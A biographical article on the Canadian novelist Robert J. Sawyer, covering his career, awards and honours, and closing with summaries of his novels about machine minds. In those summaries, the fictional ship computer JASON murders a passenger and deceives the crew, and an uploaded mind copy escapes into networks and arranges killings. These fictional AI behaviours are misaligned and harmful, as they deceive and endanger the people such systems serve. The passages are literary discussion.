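# Robert J. Sawyer: Canadian science-fiction author and commentator on machine minds

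## Who is Robert J. Sawyer, and how did he become a novelist?

Robert James Sawyer (born in Ottawa on 29 April 1960) is a Canadian science-fiction novelist who has lived in or near Toronto since infancy. He sets most of his novels in the present or near future and builds each around a scientific or philosophical question. Philosophy Now's *Robert J Sawyer* lists the nature of consciousness and the ethics of robotics among his themes. In *Robert J. Sawyer* (2023), a profile and interview in the trade magazine Locus, he counted *The Downloaded* as his 25th novel, and he has since written a sequel. ABC based its television series *FlashForward* (2009–2010) on his 1999 novel.

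Sawyer is one of eight writers, and the only Canadian, to have won the Hugo, the Nebula and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award for best novel, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Robert J. Sawyer*. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugo every year. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, a professional body, give the Nebula, which is named for the year of the work and presented the year after. A jury chooses the winner of the Campbell Memorial Award, which is separate from the former Campbell award for new writers. Sawyer has also won several Auroras, Canada's national awards for science fiction and fantasy, which are given by the Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Association.

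Most of the detail about Sawyer's early career comes from Sawyer himself, especially from *Robert J. Sawyer* (2004), the autobiography he wrote for the reference series Contemporary Authors. Outside records confirm his degree and his books, but his own account is the main source for his dealings with agents and editors.

### Television, dinosaurs and Ryerson

Both of Sawyer's parents taught at the University of Toronto. He was bad at sports and watched a lot of television instead, and he traces his sense of plot to *Search*, which NBC ran for a single season in 1972–1973. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the show, it followed the agents of an investigation company, who carried tiny cameras while a director guided them from headquarters. A Toronto station showed each episode on Tuesday at eight, and the NBC station in Buffalo showed the same episode on Wednesday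 at ten. Sawyer, who was twelve, argued with his mother every week for permission to stay up and see it again. Because he already knew the ending from Tuesday, when the twists had surprised him, he could watch how the writer had prepared it.

He also learned from the commercial breaks. Viewers could change channels during any of them, so a scriptwriter had to end every act, and nearly every scene, on a small cliffhanger. Sawyer thinks the structure of television drama is an excellent way to learn plotting, though he does not claim that the dramas are great literature. He still recommends watching a programme or reading a book twice.

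*Star Trek* was his model for world-building, which means making an invented setting convincing through well-chosen background details. He owned *The Making of Star Trek* (1968), by Stephen E. Whitfield and the show's creator, Gene Roddenberry. The book reproduced blueprints, character sketches and dozens of memos in which the production staff argued over matters as small as Vulcan family names. He watched the 79 original episodes over and over in reruns with that book in mind. The third influence he names is *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His father took him to see it in 1968, when he was eight, and he eventually saw it 25 times in cinemas. HAL, the film's murderous computer, clearly inspired a character in the first story he sold.

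Sawyer planned to become a palaeontologist and study dinosaurs until his last year of high school, when he looked into the jobs. By his count there were 24 dinosaur specialists in the world, three of them in Canada, and he saw no reason to expect one of those three to retire and make room for him. In November 1978 he went to an open day at Toronto's Ryerson Polytechnical Institute, now Toronto Metropolitan University. He signed up to tour the journalism department because it looked like a way to write for a living. Pupils who toured two departments could miss the whole school day, so on a whim he added Radio and Television Arts, with the *Star Trek* book in mind. Its control rooms reminded him of the headquarters in *Search*. The programme accepted about one applicant in five. He got in, started in September 1979 and graduated in 1982.

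That was a recession year, and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) was laying off staff, so new graduates were competing with experienced broadcasters for entry-level work. Ryerson hired Sawyer back for the 1982–1983 academic year, for C$14,000, to help teach studio production to second- and third-year students. In the Contemporary Authors entry *Sawyer, Robert J(ames) 1960-*, he explained that his time in Ryerson's control room also gave him an idea for a book. He noticed how little the selected picture on the monitor resembled the chaos on the studio floor, and he wondered about telling an entire novel from a camera's point of view. The idea became *Golden Fleece*, which is narrated by the ship's computer, JASON.

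### "Motive" and the question of Canada

By then he had already made a sale. In the summer of 1979 the Strasenburgh Planetarium in Rochester, New York, announced a contest, judged by Isaac Asimov, for a short story that it could turn into a dramatic star show. Sawyer reworked an idea from a series of audio dramas that he and his friends had scripted but never recorded. Asimov chose another story, but it had too little material to fill a show, so the planetarium's staff bought two more entries and made a trilogy. One was Sawyer's "Motive", about 5,000 words long, for which they paid him US$85. The show, *Futurescapes*, ran for 192 performances in the summer of 1980.

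No magazine printed Sawyer's story "Motive", but much of his later fiction starts there. In the story, a starship's master computer commits a murder, much as HAL does. The ship is called the *Starplex*, a name he used again for a 1996 novel, and the story also introduced the Quintaglios, the dinosaur-like aliens of his first trilogy. Sources disagree on when he sold it. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Robert J Sawyer* gives 1979, as did the author's note in one of his early novels. He wrote and entered the story that year but sold it on 18 January 1980, the date he gives in *35th anniversary of my first sale* (2015).

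He had put the address of his family's holiday home in New York State on the entry because he thought a Canadian address might count against him in an American contest. He nearly lost the sale through this ruse, because the house stood empty and the planetarium spent weeks trying to reach him. He told Ohi, in *Inklings Interview with Robert J. Sawyer* (1997), that he never worried about such prejudice again.

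When Sawyer was growing up, CTV, the country's only commercial television network, had one Canadian-made drama, *Police Surgeon*, and one Canadian-made sitcom, *The Trouble With Tracy*, both set in the United States. He was appalled to see an episode of *Police Surgeon* filmed at the Royal Ontario Museum, which he had visited every Saturday as a boy, with a false name on the building and an American flag on its flagpole. When he began to write, people warned him that a story set in Canada would not sell in the United States. Sawyer looked for the failed books, films and programmes behind this advice. He found none and concluded that everyone had assumed the rule without testing it.

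So he tested it with openly Canadian fiction. His first published science fiction was a contest entry of exactly 250 words in the New York weekly *The Village Voice* in January 1981, about a traveller from Starport Toronto stranded among the dinosaurs. Sawyer reprints it in *35 Years Ago Today* (2016) and remarks that he was already being "blatantly Canadian". *Golden Fleece* has a Canadian main character, and *End of an Era* takes place entirely in Canada. He says that no American editor, reviewer or reader has ever complained. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people who pass over a book rarely write to the author to explain why. But New York publishers kept buying his novels, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Sawyer, Robert J* gives him, along with Margaret Atwood, some of the credit for Canadian settings no longer seeming exotic to the genre's readers.

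### A bookshop and 200 articles

Between graduating in April 1982 and starting the teaching job in September, Sawyer worked at Bakka, Toronto's science-fiction bookshop, for $4.25 an hour. He spent nearly all his pay on books at the staff discount. In June the owner, John Rose, took him to the annual convention of the Canadian Booksellers Association, where publishers show retailers their forthcoming titles. Rose paid his entrance fee and his wages for the day because he thought a would-be writer should see how the retail trade works. Sawyer says he learned the business side of publishing that summer.

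His teaching job ended on 30 April 1983, and he went freelance. He had already placed an article in *Sky & Telescope* about students who planned to put an amateur telescope into orbit. Over the following years he wrote more than 200 articles, many of them for computing and personal-finance magazines, along with press releases, brochures and government newsletters. He also wrote and narrated radio documentaries about science fiction for the CBC. The corporate work paid well but bored him. He learned from it to meet deadlines and to write when he didn't feel like it, and he learned from transcribing interviews how to turn people's disjointed talk into readable speech. The income also gave him time for fiction. He told Ohi that he had a hundred thousand dollars in the bank when he switched to fiction full-time, and he advises other writers to save first, because most new businesses fail for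 lack of capital.

His fiction writing had meanwhile slowed to a handful of stories. In the summer of 1980 he had outlined *End of an Era*, a time-travel novel about dinosaurs, but eight years later he still hadn't written it.

### *Golden Fleece*

The story that changed this took him five years. In December 1982 he read a call for submissions to an anthology about life in enclosed habitats such as domed cities, and he began a story set aboard a starship. He missed the deadline and exceeded the 7,500-word limit. In *The Literary Career of Robert J. Sawyer* (1988), Sawyer lists the material he then worked into the story, including a museum exhibition about the *Titanic*, a course in classical humanities and a chapter on special relativity that he had prepared for a school physics textbook. Patrick Price, the editor of *Amazing Stories*, suggested revisions and bought the revised story on 7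 August 1987. "Golden Fleece", now a novelette of 13,000 words, was the cover story of the September 1988 issue. The magazine paid a flat US$1,650 for cover stories, more than three times what Sawyer would have earned if the story had appeared elsewhere in the issue.

Two of his Toronto friends, Terence M. Green and Andrew Weiner, had broken into the American novel market by expanding stories they had already published, and Sawyer's *Robert J. Sawyer* (1997) describes his plan as a copy of theirs. But he wrote the dinosaur novel, *End of an Era*, first. He finished it in December 1988 and sent the *Amazing* issue to Richard Curtis, a literary agent in New York, who agreed in January to represent the book. Three publishers turned it down. Without waiting for their decisions, Sawyer had begun expanding "Golden Fleece" to 60,000 words, about the shortest length at which a science-fiction novel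 could then sell. He completed it by October 1989, and Curtis sold it within six weeks to Warner Books, the first publisher he tried.

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Robert J. Sawyer* dates *Golden Fleece* to 1989, a common error that probably arose because Sawyer finished the manuscript that year. Warner published the book under its Questar imprint in December 1990, according to the edition details in Sawyer's *Opening Chapters* (1990), and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also lists it under 1990.

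During the long wait for publication, Sawyer took advice from John E. Stith, an established novelist he had met on CompuServe, an early online service. Stith told him that publishers do almost nothing to promote a first novel released only as a cheap paperback, and that he should make his own bound galleys, the advance copies publishers normally send to reviewers and booksellers. Sawyer paid a University of Toronto copy shop to print 77 of them and mailed them to reviewers. One went to Orson Scott Card, a novelist who wrote the book column in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. On 24 July 1990, Card phoned to say that he loved the book and would give it a rave review.

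*Golden Fleece* still flopped. Sawyer blames a horrendous cover and the decision by Waldenbooks, a big American chain, not to stock it. Curtis had offered Warner *End of an Era* as a second novel, but just before Christmas, in the same month that *Golden Fleece* came out, the editor declined to publish anything more by Sawyer. Warner could have seen few actual sales by then, so the low orders from bookshops probably decided the matter. Curtis warned Sawyer that any new publisher would first ask why he had left Warner.

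Then Card, in his review of the year, named *Golden Fleece* the best science-fiction novel of 1990. (The Contemporary Authors entry lists this as an honour from the magazine, but it was one columnist's choice.) Sawyer had finished a third novel, *Far-Seer*, which Curtis thought a masterpiece. With Card's praise and the other good reviews in hand, Curtis auctioned Sawyer's next two books, and Peter Heck of Ace Science Fiction won. The 77 home-made galleys seem to have been well worth the money, since a paperback with poor orders and no promotion from its publisher might otherwise never have reached Card.

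Sawyer gave up other writing only at this point. *Sawyer, Robert J(ames) 1960-* says he dropped freelance work as soon as he found an agent, but the author's note in *Golden Fleece*, which he reprints in *An Evolving Career* (1998), says that in December 1990 he was still dividing his days between business journalism, corporate writing and science fiction.

### The Quintaglio books and *End of an Era*

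*Far-Seer* came out in June 1992. Its hero, Afsan, is a young Quintaglio apprenticed to the court astrologer. His name is NASFA, the name of Sawyer's high-school science-fiction club, spelled backwards. Afsan uses a newly invented telescope to discover that his world is a moon and will one day crash into the planet it circles, but priests and rulers do not want to hear this.

Sawyer had not intended to write a sequel to *Far-Seer* until Curtis suggested one. He took its framework from Freud's remark about three great blows to humanity's view of itself, from the new astronomy, Darwin and Freud's own account of the unconscious. *Far-Seer* already had a Galileo figure. In *Fossil Hunter*, Afsan's son Toroca reads the fossil record and works out that his people evolved somewhere else. *Foreigner* adds a saurian Freud, Mokleb, who investigates the fierce territorial instinct that keeps Quintaglios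 from working together on their escape. Ace had asked for this third book, but Sawyer says he hated every minute of writing it, and he decided to make it the last in the series. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates *Fossil Hunter* to 1992, but Sawyer's list of first editions gives May 1993, and Locus and the Contemporary Authors entry also give 1993. *Foreigner* followed in March 1994.

Reviewers liked all three books, but accounts of their sales differ. According to *Sawyer, Robert J(ames) 1960-*, the sales of *Far-Seer* matched its reviews. Sawyer writes that none of the trilogy sold particularly well, and he blames covers that made the books look like fantasy. Neither account gives figures. Ace's request for a third volume suggests that the first had at least not failed, but an author has little reason to invent poor sales, and what happened next fits his account better.

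*End of an Era* appeared in November 1994, six years after he had finished it. Ace had announced it in 1992, then held it until the trilogy was complete. In the novel, two palaeontologists travel back to the Cretaceous to learn what killed the dinosaurs. It has nothing to do with the Quintaglios, but it came straight after three books about intelligent dinosaurs, also featured dinosaurs, and had "End" in its title, so people took it for the last volume of the series, and it sold badly.

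Sawyer thought this left him worse off than a beginner. He reasoned that a publisher can hope an unknown writer will become the next Asimov, but after a writer's first five novels it knows whether that has happened. Instead of buying his sixth, Ace or any other publisher could sign a first-time novelist for less money.

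## How did he win the Nebula, Hugo and Campbell awards, and how has Canada honoured him?

Sawyer responded by writing his sixth novel without a contract, taking as long as it needed and making it the most ambitious story he could manage. The weak sales of the Quintaglio books are a likelier cause than the failure of *End of an Era*, which Sawyer gives as his reason but which came too late. The Ontario Arts Council gave him a grant towards the new book in 1993, and the magazine *Analog* began to serialise it in its mid-December 1994 issue, a month after *End of an Era* came out.

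He also wanted to stop disguising his subjects. He had meant *Far-Seer* as a comment on the Catholic Church's stance on birth control, but the story is set on an alien world and never mentions the Church. One of the very few changes Warner had asked for in *Golden Fleece* was to cut a reference to "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a computer-controlled missile defence. This time Sawyer decided to write about abortion directly.

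### *The Terminal Experiment*

Peter Hobson, the hero of *The Terminal Experiment*, is a biomedical engineer in Toronto who wants surgeons to be certain that a donor is dead before they remove organs. He builds an unusually sensitive electroencephalograph, a machine that records the brain's electrical activity. When a patient dies, the machine detects a small electrical field leaving the brain, and Hobson's friend Sarkar declares it a soul. Sawyer saw the abortion debate as a dispute over when life begins or, in religious terms, when the soul enters the body. Hobson tests pregnant women to learn when the soul arrives, and finds it at about ten weeks. The novel is also a murder mystery in which the suspects are computer copies of Hobson's mind.

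Peter Heck, who had bought Sawyer's earlier books for Ace, had left to write mysteries, and his successor rejected the manuscript. She wrote that she would consider it only if Sawyer dropped every reference to the soul and to abortion, which would have kept the murder plot but removed the book's premise. He refused, and Richard Curtis sent the book to five publishers in another auction. HarperCollins bought it for HarperPrism, a paperback science-fiction line it was starting. Curtis also sold the serial rights to *Analog*, which ran the whole text in four parts as "Hobson's Choice". The HarperPrism edition followed in 1995.

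The novel won the Nebula for 1995 and reached the Hugo ballot. Sawyer says that HarperPrism published exactly the text Ace had rejected, and that a cut version would be forgotten today, though nobody can test that second claim. The *Analog* serial probably helped, since it put the complete novel in front of many Nebula voters before the book was in the shops. They also knew Sawyer, who had sat on the board of their organisation, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA), from 1992 to 1995. He adds that the book came 53rd in Amazon's sales of all titles that year, but Amazon had only opened in July, and its first customers were the sort of people who read science fiction about computers.

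Steven H Silver, reviewing the novel, liked its pace and characters but complained that the reader has no real chance of working out who is guilty.

### The near future, and half a term as president

Sawyer now had ideas for two novels and was torn between them, because he had grown up on stories about spaceships and aliens but his most successful book had neither. He decided to write both novels. *Starplex* (1996) is set aboard a starship, and in it Sawyer tries to address every outstanding puzzle in modern astrophysics. Ace, which had turned down *The Terminal Experiment*, bought it from the briefest outline he had ever written. *Frameshift* (1997) is set in the present day and is about genetic testing. Its hero has Huntington's disease.

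He wrote *Frameshift* without a contract too, but his editor at HarperPrism had left because of ill health, and Curtis could not sell the book. Sawyer switched to another agent, Ralph Vicinanza, whose clients included Stephen King, and Vicinanza sold it to David G. Hartwell at Tor, the largest science-fiction publisher. It became Sawyer's first hardcover, sold well and reached the Hugo ballot.

For the next several years he set every novel in the present or near future, aiming, in his words, "to combine the intimately human with the grandly cosmic." He did not need to make this change to contend for awards, since *Starplex* had reached the final ballots for both the Hugo and the Nebula. The argument for the change was that it could bring him more readers. *Calculating God* (2000), in which an alien lands in Toronto and claims to have proof of God's existence, was a top-ten bestseller in Canada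 on general lists that covered all kinds of fiction.

In 1998 the members of SFWA elected him president. He had led the campaign to create SFWA's Canadian region and served as its first director. As a candidate he promised a referendum on several contentious questions, including whether to add a Nebula for scripts and whether to make members requalify periodically. He beat Norman Spinrad, a former president, by a margin of about three to two.

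Many members opposed requalification, and Sawyer angered others when he dismissed one paid worker and one volunteer, although most of the board supported him. He resigned halfway through his one-year term as president, and the vice-president, Paul Levinson, took over. The referendum held before he left put a good part of his programme into effect. It created the script award and allowed writers to qualify for membership with electronic sales and with sales outside North America. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction wrongly dates the presidency to 2000. Sawyer gives the right year in his autobiography but does not mention that he resigned.

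### *Hominids*

Until he was 23, Sawyer thought that religious people were deluding themselves. In October 1983, a consulting firm hired him to edit the licence application for an interfaith television channel, later Vision TV. He spent nine months among Christians, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and others, and found most of them thoughtful and well read, though he remained an agnostic. In 2010 he told Andrea Kail of *Lightspeed* magazine that *The Terminal Experiment* and *Calculating God* came out of a wish not to ridicule or dismiss people who see the world differently. *Hominids* (2002), by contrast, portrays a people incapable of religious belief.

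The novel has two parallel Earths, ours and one where Neanderthals survived and we died out. Ponter Boddit, a Neanderthal physicist, is running a quantum-computing experiment when it throws him into our world. He lands in the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a real laboratory deep in a mine in northern Ontario. After he vanishes from his own Earth, his partner and colleague, Adikor Huld, goes on trial there for murdering him.

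The trial shows how Neanderthal society works. Everyone wears an implant that transmits a record of their actions to an archive, so crime is rare and innocent people can normally prove their innocence. Huld can't, because the rock above his laboratory blocked the signal. The courts sterilise violent criminals and their close relatives. John Clute, who wrote the entry on Sawyer in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, observes that each world looks partly utopian and partly dystopian from the other, though Sawyer generally makes the Neanderthal world more attractive. The Neanderthals have developed advanced technology out of a hunter-gatherer way of life. They are also genetically incapable of understanding religion, so the idea of a universe arranged around the human story makes no sense to them.

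The book therefore argues that people can be decent without gods or an afterlife. This argument is flawed because Sawyer's Neanderthals also live under constant recording and breed violence out of their population, and either policy alone could explain their good behaviour.

Publishers Weekly praised the trilogy that begins with *Hominids* as some of the most stimulating speculation since Robert A. Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and Sawyer uses the line to advertise the books. Clute is less enthusiastic. He thinks hard science fiction, which stays close to real science, too often gives a highly intelligent species one ruling biological trait, as if it had evolved for a narrow niche. He made that objection to the territorial Quintaglios, and he sees something similar in the Neanderthals' dependence on menstrual cycles. He praises the ideas in much of Sawyer's later work more than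 the novels themselves, finding it most effective as a series of "strongly argued Thought Experiments".

*Hominids* won the Hugo in 2003, when the World Science Fiction Convention met in Toronto. The location may have helped, because more voters than usual were probably Canadian. But *Hominids* lost at the Auroras, which were held at the same convention. The Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Association's *1980-2012 Aurora Awards* lists Karl Schroeder's *Permanence* as that year's winner.

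Both sequels, *Humans* and *Hybrids*, came out in 2003. *Humans* lost the next Aurora, which Canadians vote on, to *Blind Lake*, by Sawyer's close friend Robert Charles Wilson. Locus' *2017 Aurora Awards Winners* (2017) reports that the Neanderthal trilogy later won a special "Best of the Decade" category for work first published from 2001 to 2010. *Blind Lake* was among the other finalists.

### *Mindscan* and the eight winners

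*Mindscan* (2005), about a doomed man who pays for a copy of his mind in an artificial body, won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award in 2006, giving Sawyer all three awards. CSFFA's *Lifetime Achievement Award for Sawyer* (2013) also counts eight writers who have won all three: Paolo Bacigalupi, David Brin, Arthur C. Clarke, Joe Haldeman, Frederik Pohl, Kim Stanley Robinson, Sawyer and Connie Willis. Kail counted seven in 2010, the year Bacigalupi completed the set.

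Sawyer won the Nebula, Hugo and Campbell awards with three books over ten years, whereas Clarke, Pohl, Haldeman and Bacigalupi each won all three with a single book. His wins are arguably better evidence of steady work, because fellow writers, fans and a jury each picked a different novel. Neither *Hominids* nor *Mindscan* won the Aurora.

### *FlashForward* on television

Sawyer reached his largest audience through *Flashforward* (Tor, 1999), a novel that won none of the three awards. In it, an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, lets everyone on Earth see a couple of minutes of their own lives about twenty years ahead. David S. Goyer and Brannon Braga wrote a television pilot based on the novel. ABC ordered 13 episodes in May 2009 and later extended the season to 22.

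Before he sold the rights, Sawyer met the producers in Los Angeles, and they told him what they would change, so he could have turned them down. According to him, all the major changes were meant to keep people flipping channels from noticing that the show was science fiction. FBI agents in Los Angeles replaced the physicists at CERN, and the visions no longer reached far enough ahead to need futuristic skylines.

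Sawyer consulted on every episode and wrote the nineteenth, "Course Correction". He reckons he won about half of his arguments with Goyer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Sawyer with developing the series, which overstates his part. The show ended after one season. He admitted to Kail that it had not been as successful as they wanted, but it brought him new readers and a lot of money.

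### Auroras

Canada's main recognition of Sawyer has come from its science-fiction readers. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Aurora Awards Winners By Name* lists 17 Auroras for him from 48 nominations. Nine are for best novel, more than anyone else has won for novels in English. The Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Association's record confirms the first seven.

| Year of award | Winning novel | One of the novels it beat |
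|---|---|---|
| 1992 | *Golden Fleece* | William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, *The Difference Engine* |
| 1996 | *The Terminal Experiment* | Guy Gavriel Kay, *The Lions of Al-Rassan* |
| 1997 | *Starplex* | Terence M. Green, *Shadow of Ashland* |
| 2000 | *Flashforward* | Nalo Hopkinson, *Brown Girl in the Ring* |
| 2010 | *Wake* | Edward Willett, *Terra Insegura* |
| 2011 | *Watch* | Guy Gavriel Kay, *Under Heaven* |
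| 2012 | *Wonder* | David Nickle, *Eutopia* |
| 2017 | *Quantum Night* | Madeline Ashby, *Company Town* |
| 2026 | *The Downloaded 2* | Silvia Moreno-Garcia, *The Bewitching* |

Some biographies date the first four wins a year too early. *Golden Fleece* lost to Kay's *Tigana* in 1991. The category covered two years of publication at the time, so the book was eligible again in 1992, when it won.

Sawyer's most recent win is an Aurora Award for a sequel that Audible released as an audiobook in 2025 and Shadowpaw Press then published in print. CSFFA's *2026 Aurora Award Ballot* (2026) lists it as a finalist, and Quill & Quire's *Winners named for 2026 Aurora Awards* (2026) reports that it won on 9 August.

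Canadian fans choose the Aurora winners by popular vote, and the competition varies a good deal from year to year. *Golden Fleece* beat a novel by two of the best-known writers in the field. The five books that *Wonder* beat all came from two small presses, ChiZine and EDGE, while Penguin published *Wonder*.

His other Auroras include five for short fiction. One of those stories, "Just Like Old Times", also won the Arthur Ellis Award, Canada's top prize for crime writing. In 2013 CSFFA gave him a lifetime achievement award, which Quill & Quire says was for promoting science and science fiction and for mentoring new writers. His work with other writers included coordinating a group of Toronto science-fiction writers from 1984 to 1992 and later editing a line of novels for Red Deer Press. Hartwell, his editor at Tor, called him "very generous to young writers".

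CSFFA announced the prize as its first lifetime award to an author in 30 years and only the fourth ever. Locus' *Sawyer Wins Lifetime Achievement Award* (2013) names the earlier three recipients as A. E. van Vogt, Phyllis Gotlieb and Judith Merril, with Merril's award in 1983. The association's own list complicates this claim because it includes a second lifetime award to Merril, for editing, in 1986. The awards' administrator also told File 770 (2013) that Dennis Mullin had received one in 2008 for more than 20 years of work on the Auroras. Mullin was not an author, so the announcement's wording is still technically correct.

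Sawyer received the award in Ottawa on 6 October 2013. At the same ceremony, his novel *Triggers* lost to Tanya Huff's *The Silvered* (Locus, *2013 Aurora Awards Winners*, 2013). Huff, like Sawyer, had worked at the Bakka bookshop.

### National and provincial honours

Sawyer's first official honour was the Queen Elizabeth II Diamond Jubilee Medal in 2012, a commemorative medal given to some 60,000 Canadians. The Order of Canada is much more selective. He became a Member, the first of its three ranks, in 2016 for his achievements as a science-fiction writer and mentor and for his contributions as a futurist, someone who studies possible futures. He was then named to the Order of Ontario on the 2017 list, which the province announced in January 2018, so both years appear in accounts of his career. The Ontario citation describes him as one of the world's leading science-fiction writers and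 praises his support for Canadian fiction.

Sawyer describes himself as the first person to enter either order specifically for work in science fiction. Margaret Atwood had joined the Order of Canada decades earlier, but for her writing as a whole.

Laurentian University gave him an honorary doctorate of letters in 2007, and the University of Winnipeg gave him an honorary doctorate of laws in 2014. Laurentian is in Sudbury, where Ponter Boddit arrives in *Hominids*. In 2005 the Region of Waterloo, also in Ontario, chose that novel as the one book it encouraged all 490,000 of its residents to read.

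### How many novels?

Sawyer has published 26 novels, though many accounts still credit him with 25, which leaves out *The Downloaded 2*. In his acceptance speech for the lifetime award, *Accepting Lifetime Achievement Aurora Award*, Sawyer (2013) counted 22 novels and 44 short stories, and joked that people kept telling him he could stop now. He has since published *Quantum Night* (2016), *The Oppenheimer Alternative* (2020), *The Downloaded* (2023) and *The Downloaded 2* (2025). Counting by title gives the same total, with three trilogies and 17 other books.

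## How did machine minds and copied minds become a recurring subject of his novels?

At least eight of Sawyer's 26 novels depend on a mind that runs on a machine. He started writing from non-human points of view early. According to his autobiography, he wrote his first story, "Bobby Bug", when he was six or seven. His first sale, "Motive", had a murderous computer.

Sawyer told Philosophy Now that he always works out a novel's philosophical argument before its characters and plot. He thinks science fiction can test human nature in ways that would be unethical or impossible in real life. Copying a mind is a good example, because an experimenter could put the same person in two different situations and compare the results. He also expects people to copy minds one day, since he sees nothing mystical about consciousness. "There is nothing inherently unknowable," he said in *Robert J. Sawyer on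 Quantum Night* (2016), an interview with a podcaster who goes by Socrates.

Sawyer probably also writes about machine minds because he likes to combine science fiction with murder mysteries, and thinking machines make good murderers and suspects.

### *Golden Fleece*

JASON, the computer that runs the colony ship *Argo*, narrates all of *Golden Fleece*, so the reader knows from the start that it killed Diana Chandler. The suspense is in whether her former husband, Aaron Rossman, will find out. JASON can normally read people's emotions through its sensors, but it can't read Aaron's because childhood abuse has left him extremely guarded. JASON therefore scans his brain, builds a working simulation of it and consults the simulation to predict what Aaron will do.

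JASON is hiding a terrible truth from the people on board and believes it is protecting them. Aaron thinks people should know everything. In his *Book Club Guide* to the novel, Sawyer asks readers to decide which of them is right and points out that each position seems reasonable to the one who holds it. Aaron solves the murder despite JASON's efforts.

Sawyer intended the book as a parable about unreliable software, aimed at Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing. According to the preface to his *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he submitted eight short essays with his resignation to explain why nobody would be able to trust the software. Sawyer heard Parnas speak at the University of Toronto.

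In *Introduction to the Mexican edition of Golden Fleece*, Sawyer (1992) summarised the warning that programmers could never remove enough bugs for such a system to work properly the first time it was used, and that a country under nuclear attack wouldn't get a second try. He wrote that this argument led him to create JASON, a "very buggy" character.

The parable doesn't fit the plot very well. Parnas worried about a program that would fail because nobody could test it under real conditions, whereas JASON kills on purpose and can defend its reasons. A computer with the same aims and no bugs might have killed Diana too. With the reference to Star Wars cut, few readers can have guessed what Sawyer meant.

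Orson Scott Card called JASON "the deepest computer character in all of science fiction", but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the book's mixture of Greek myth and hard science slightly overdone. Sawyer acknowledges the debt to HAL with a joke about names. The letters H, A and L each come just before I, B and M in the alphabet, and J, C and N, which sound like "Jason" when read aloud, come just after them.

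### *The Terminal Experiment*

JASON's simulation of Aaron led directly to Sawyer's first novel about copied minds, often called uploads, which are duplicates of people's minds running on machines. Sawyer had begun outlining a sequel to *Golden Fleece* called *The Trojan War*, in which robots would recreate human minds to help them fight aliens. Sawyer (1998) explains in *A Golden Fleece Sequel?* that the simulations interested him more than the war, so he dropped the sequel and wrote *The Terminal Experiment*.

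After Peter Hobson announces that he has detected the soul, everyone wants to know what the afterlife is like, and he can't tell them. His friend Sarkar, a specialist in artificial intelligence, proposes to find out by scanning Peter's brain and altering the copy. They make three:

- **Spirit** has lost every connection to do with the body. Sarkar hopes that what remains will resemble a mind after death.
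- **Ambrotos** has lost all concern about ageing and dying. Peter has heard of a new treatment that promises immortality, and he wants to know how someone who expected to live forever would think.
- **Control** is unaltered, so that they can compare the others with it.

Sawyer (1996) says in *Writing The Terminal Experiment* that he wanted to work out what a human mind would be like if it knew it was immortal or already dead.

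The copies escape into the global computer network, and one of them starts killing. It hires a hitman to murder Hans Larsen, who has slept with Peter's wife, Cathy. Then it goes after her cold father, Rod, whom it blames for her affair. Rod takes an antidepressant that reacts dangerously with ordinary gravy, so the copy alters his regular order at a fast-food delivery company.

The murderer is Control, the unaltered copy, although Peter and Sarkar suspect that they accidentally removed the murderer's conscience when they altered one of the others. Sawyer's *Novel Synopsis* (1994) explains that Control knows it is a simulation and reasons that it therefore has no soul and will never face judgement. Peter had also been confiding in it about his marriage. Sarkar releases a computer virus against each copy, but Spirit has found a way to defeat the viruses. Sarkar then scans the brain of a dying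 detective, Sandra Philo, and her copy hunts Control through the network and destroys it.

The twist shows that Control was not a valid control. Unlike Peter, it knew it was a copy, and that mattered more than anything Sarkar had deleted. Still, Spirit and Ambrotos also lack souls and don't kill anyone, so Control's reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Spirit is a poor model too, because it kept Peter's memories and became much cleverer than he was, whereas when Peter dies in the epilogue, his soul keeps none of his memories. Sawyer doesn't mind if readers guess the murderer. In his *Book Club Guide* to this novel, he says that with three suspects, a third of readers should guess right by chance, and that the real puzzle is why Control did it.

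### *Mindscan*

Nobody in *The Terminal Experiment* doubts which Peter is the real one, but in *Mindscan* the copy claims to be the real person and wants legal recognition. Sawyer took the premise of *Mindscan* from his story "Shed Skin", which he wrote for an anthology by past and present staff of the Bakka bookshop. In his pitch to Tor, reprinted in *Novel Outline* (2003), he promised a thriller about whether an upload would inherit its original's property and legal personhood, and about what people would do with the bodies left behind.

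In 2045, Jake Sullivan, heir to a Canadian brewing fortune, has the brain disorder that left his father in a permanent vegetative state. He pays a company called Immortex to copy his mind into an android body, which will take over his life. The scan doesn't kill him, so there are two Jakes. Under the Immortex contract, the original gives up his legal identity and retires to a luxury village on the far side of the Moon, and he can never come back.

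Both Jakes remember the same childhood, and both remember agreeing to the scan. If memory and character make someone Jake, they have equal claims to his life. But they can't be one person, because they are in different places and soon want different things. Under the contract, this difficulty is easy to overlook as long as the original expects to die soon. Then doctors cure him, and he has decades to live, but the android has his home and money, and Immortex won't let him leave. He takes hostages and demands his life back.

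The court case concerns another customer, Karen Bessarian, a rich 85-year-old children's author who had herself copied so she could control her copyrights forever. When the original Karen dies on the Moon, a Michigan court has to decide whether the android is still Karen, or whether Karen is dead and her son can inherit. Her lawyer compares her cause to earlier civil-rights struggles, but the android loses the case, according to Sawyer's *Book Club Guide* to *Mindscan*.

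Sawyer gave the court the easier of the two cases, because the original Karen is dead and can't dispute the android's claim. The original Jake does dispute his android's claim, so even a victory for Karen would not have settled which Jake owned the house.

The trial also includes an argument about souls that Sawyer considers one of his best contributions to the philosophy of the subject. A lawyer asks a philosophy professor whether a soul could follow a scanned mind into a new body. Sawyer's answer is that it could go wherever it liked, because theologians say souls have free will. But this only shows that the soul might have moved, and with two living Jakes, nobody could tell which one it had chosen.

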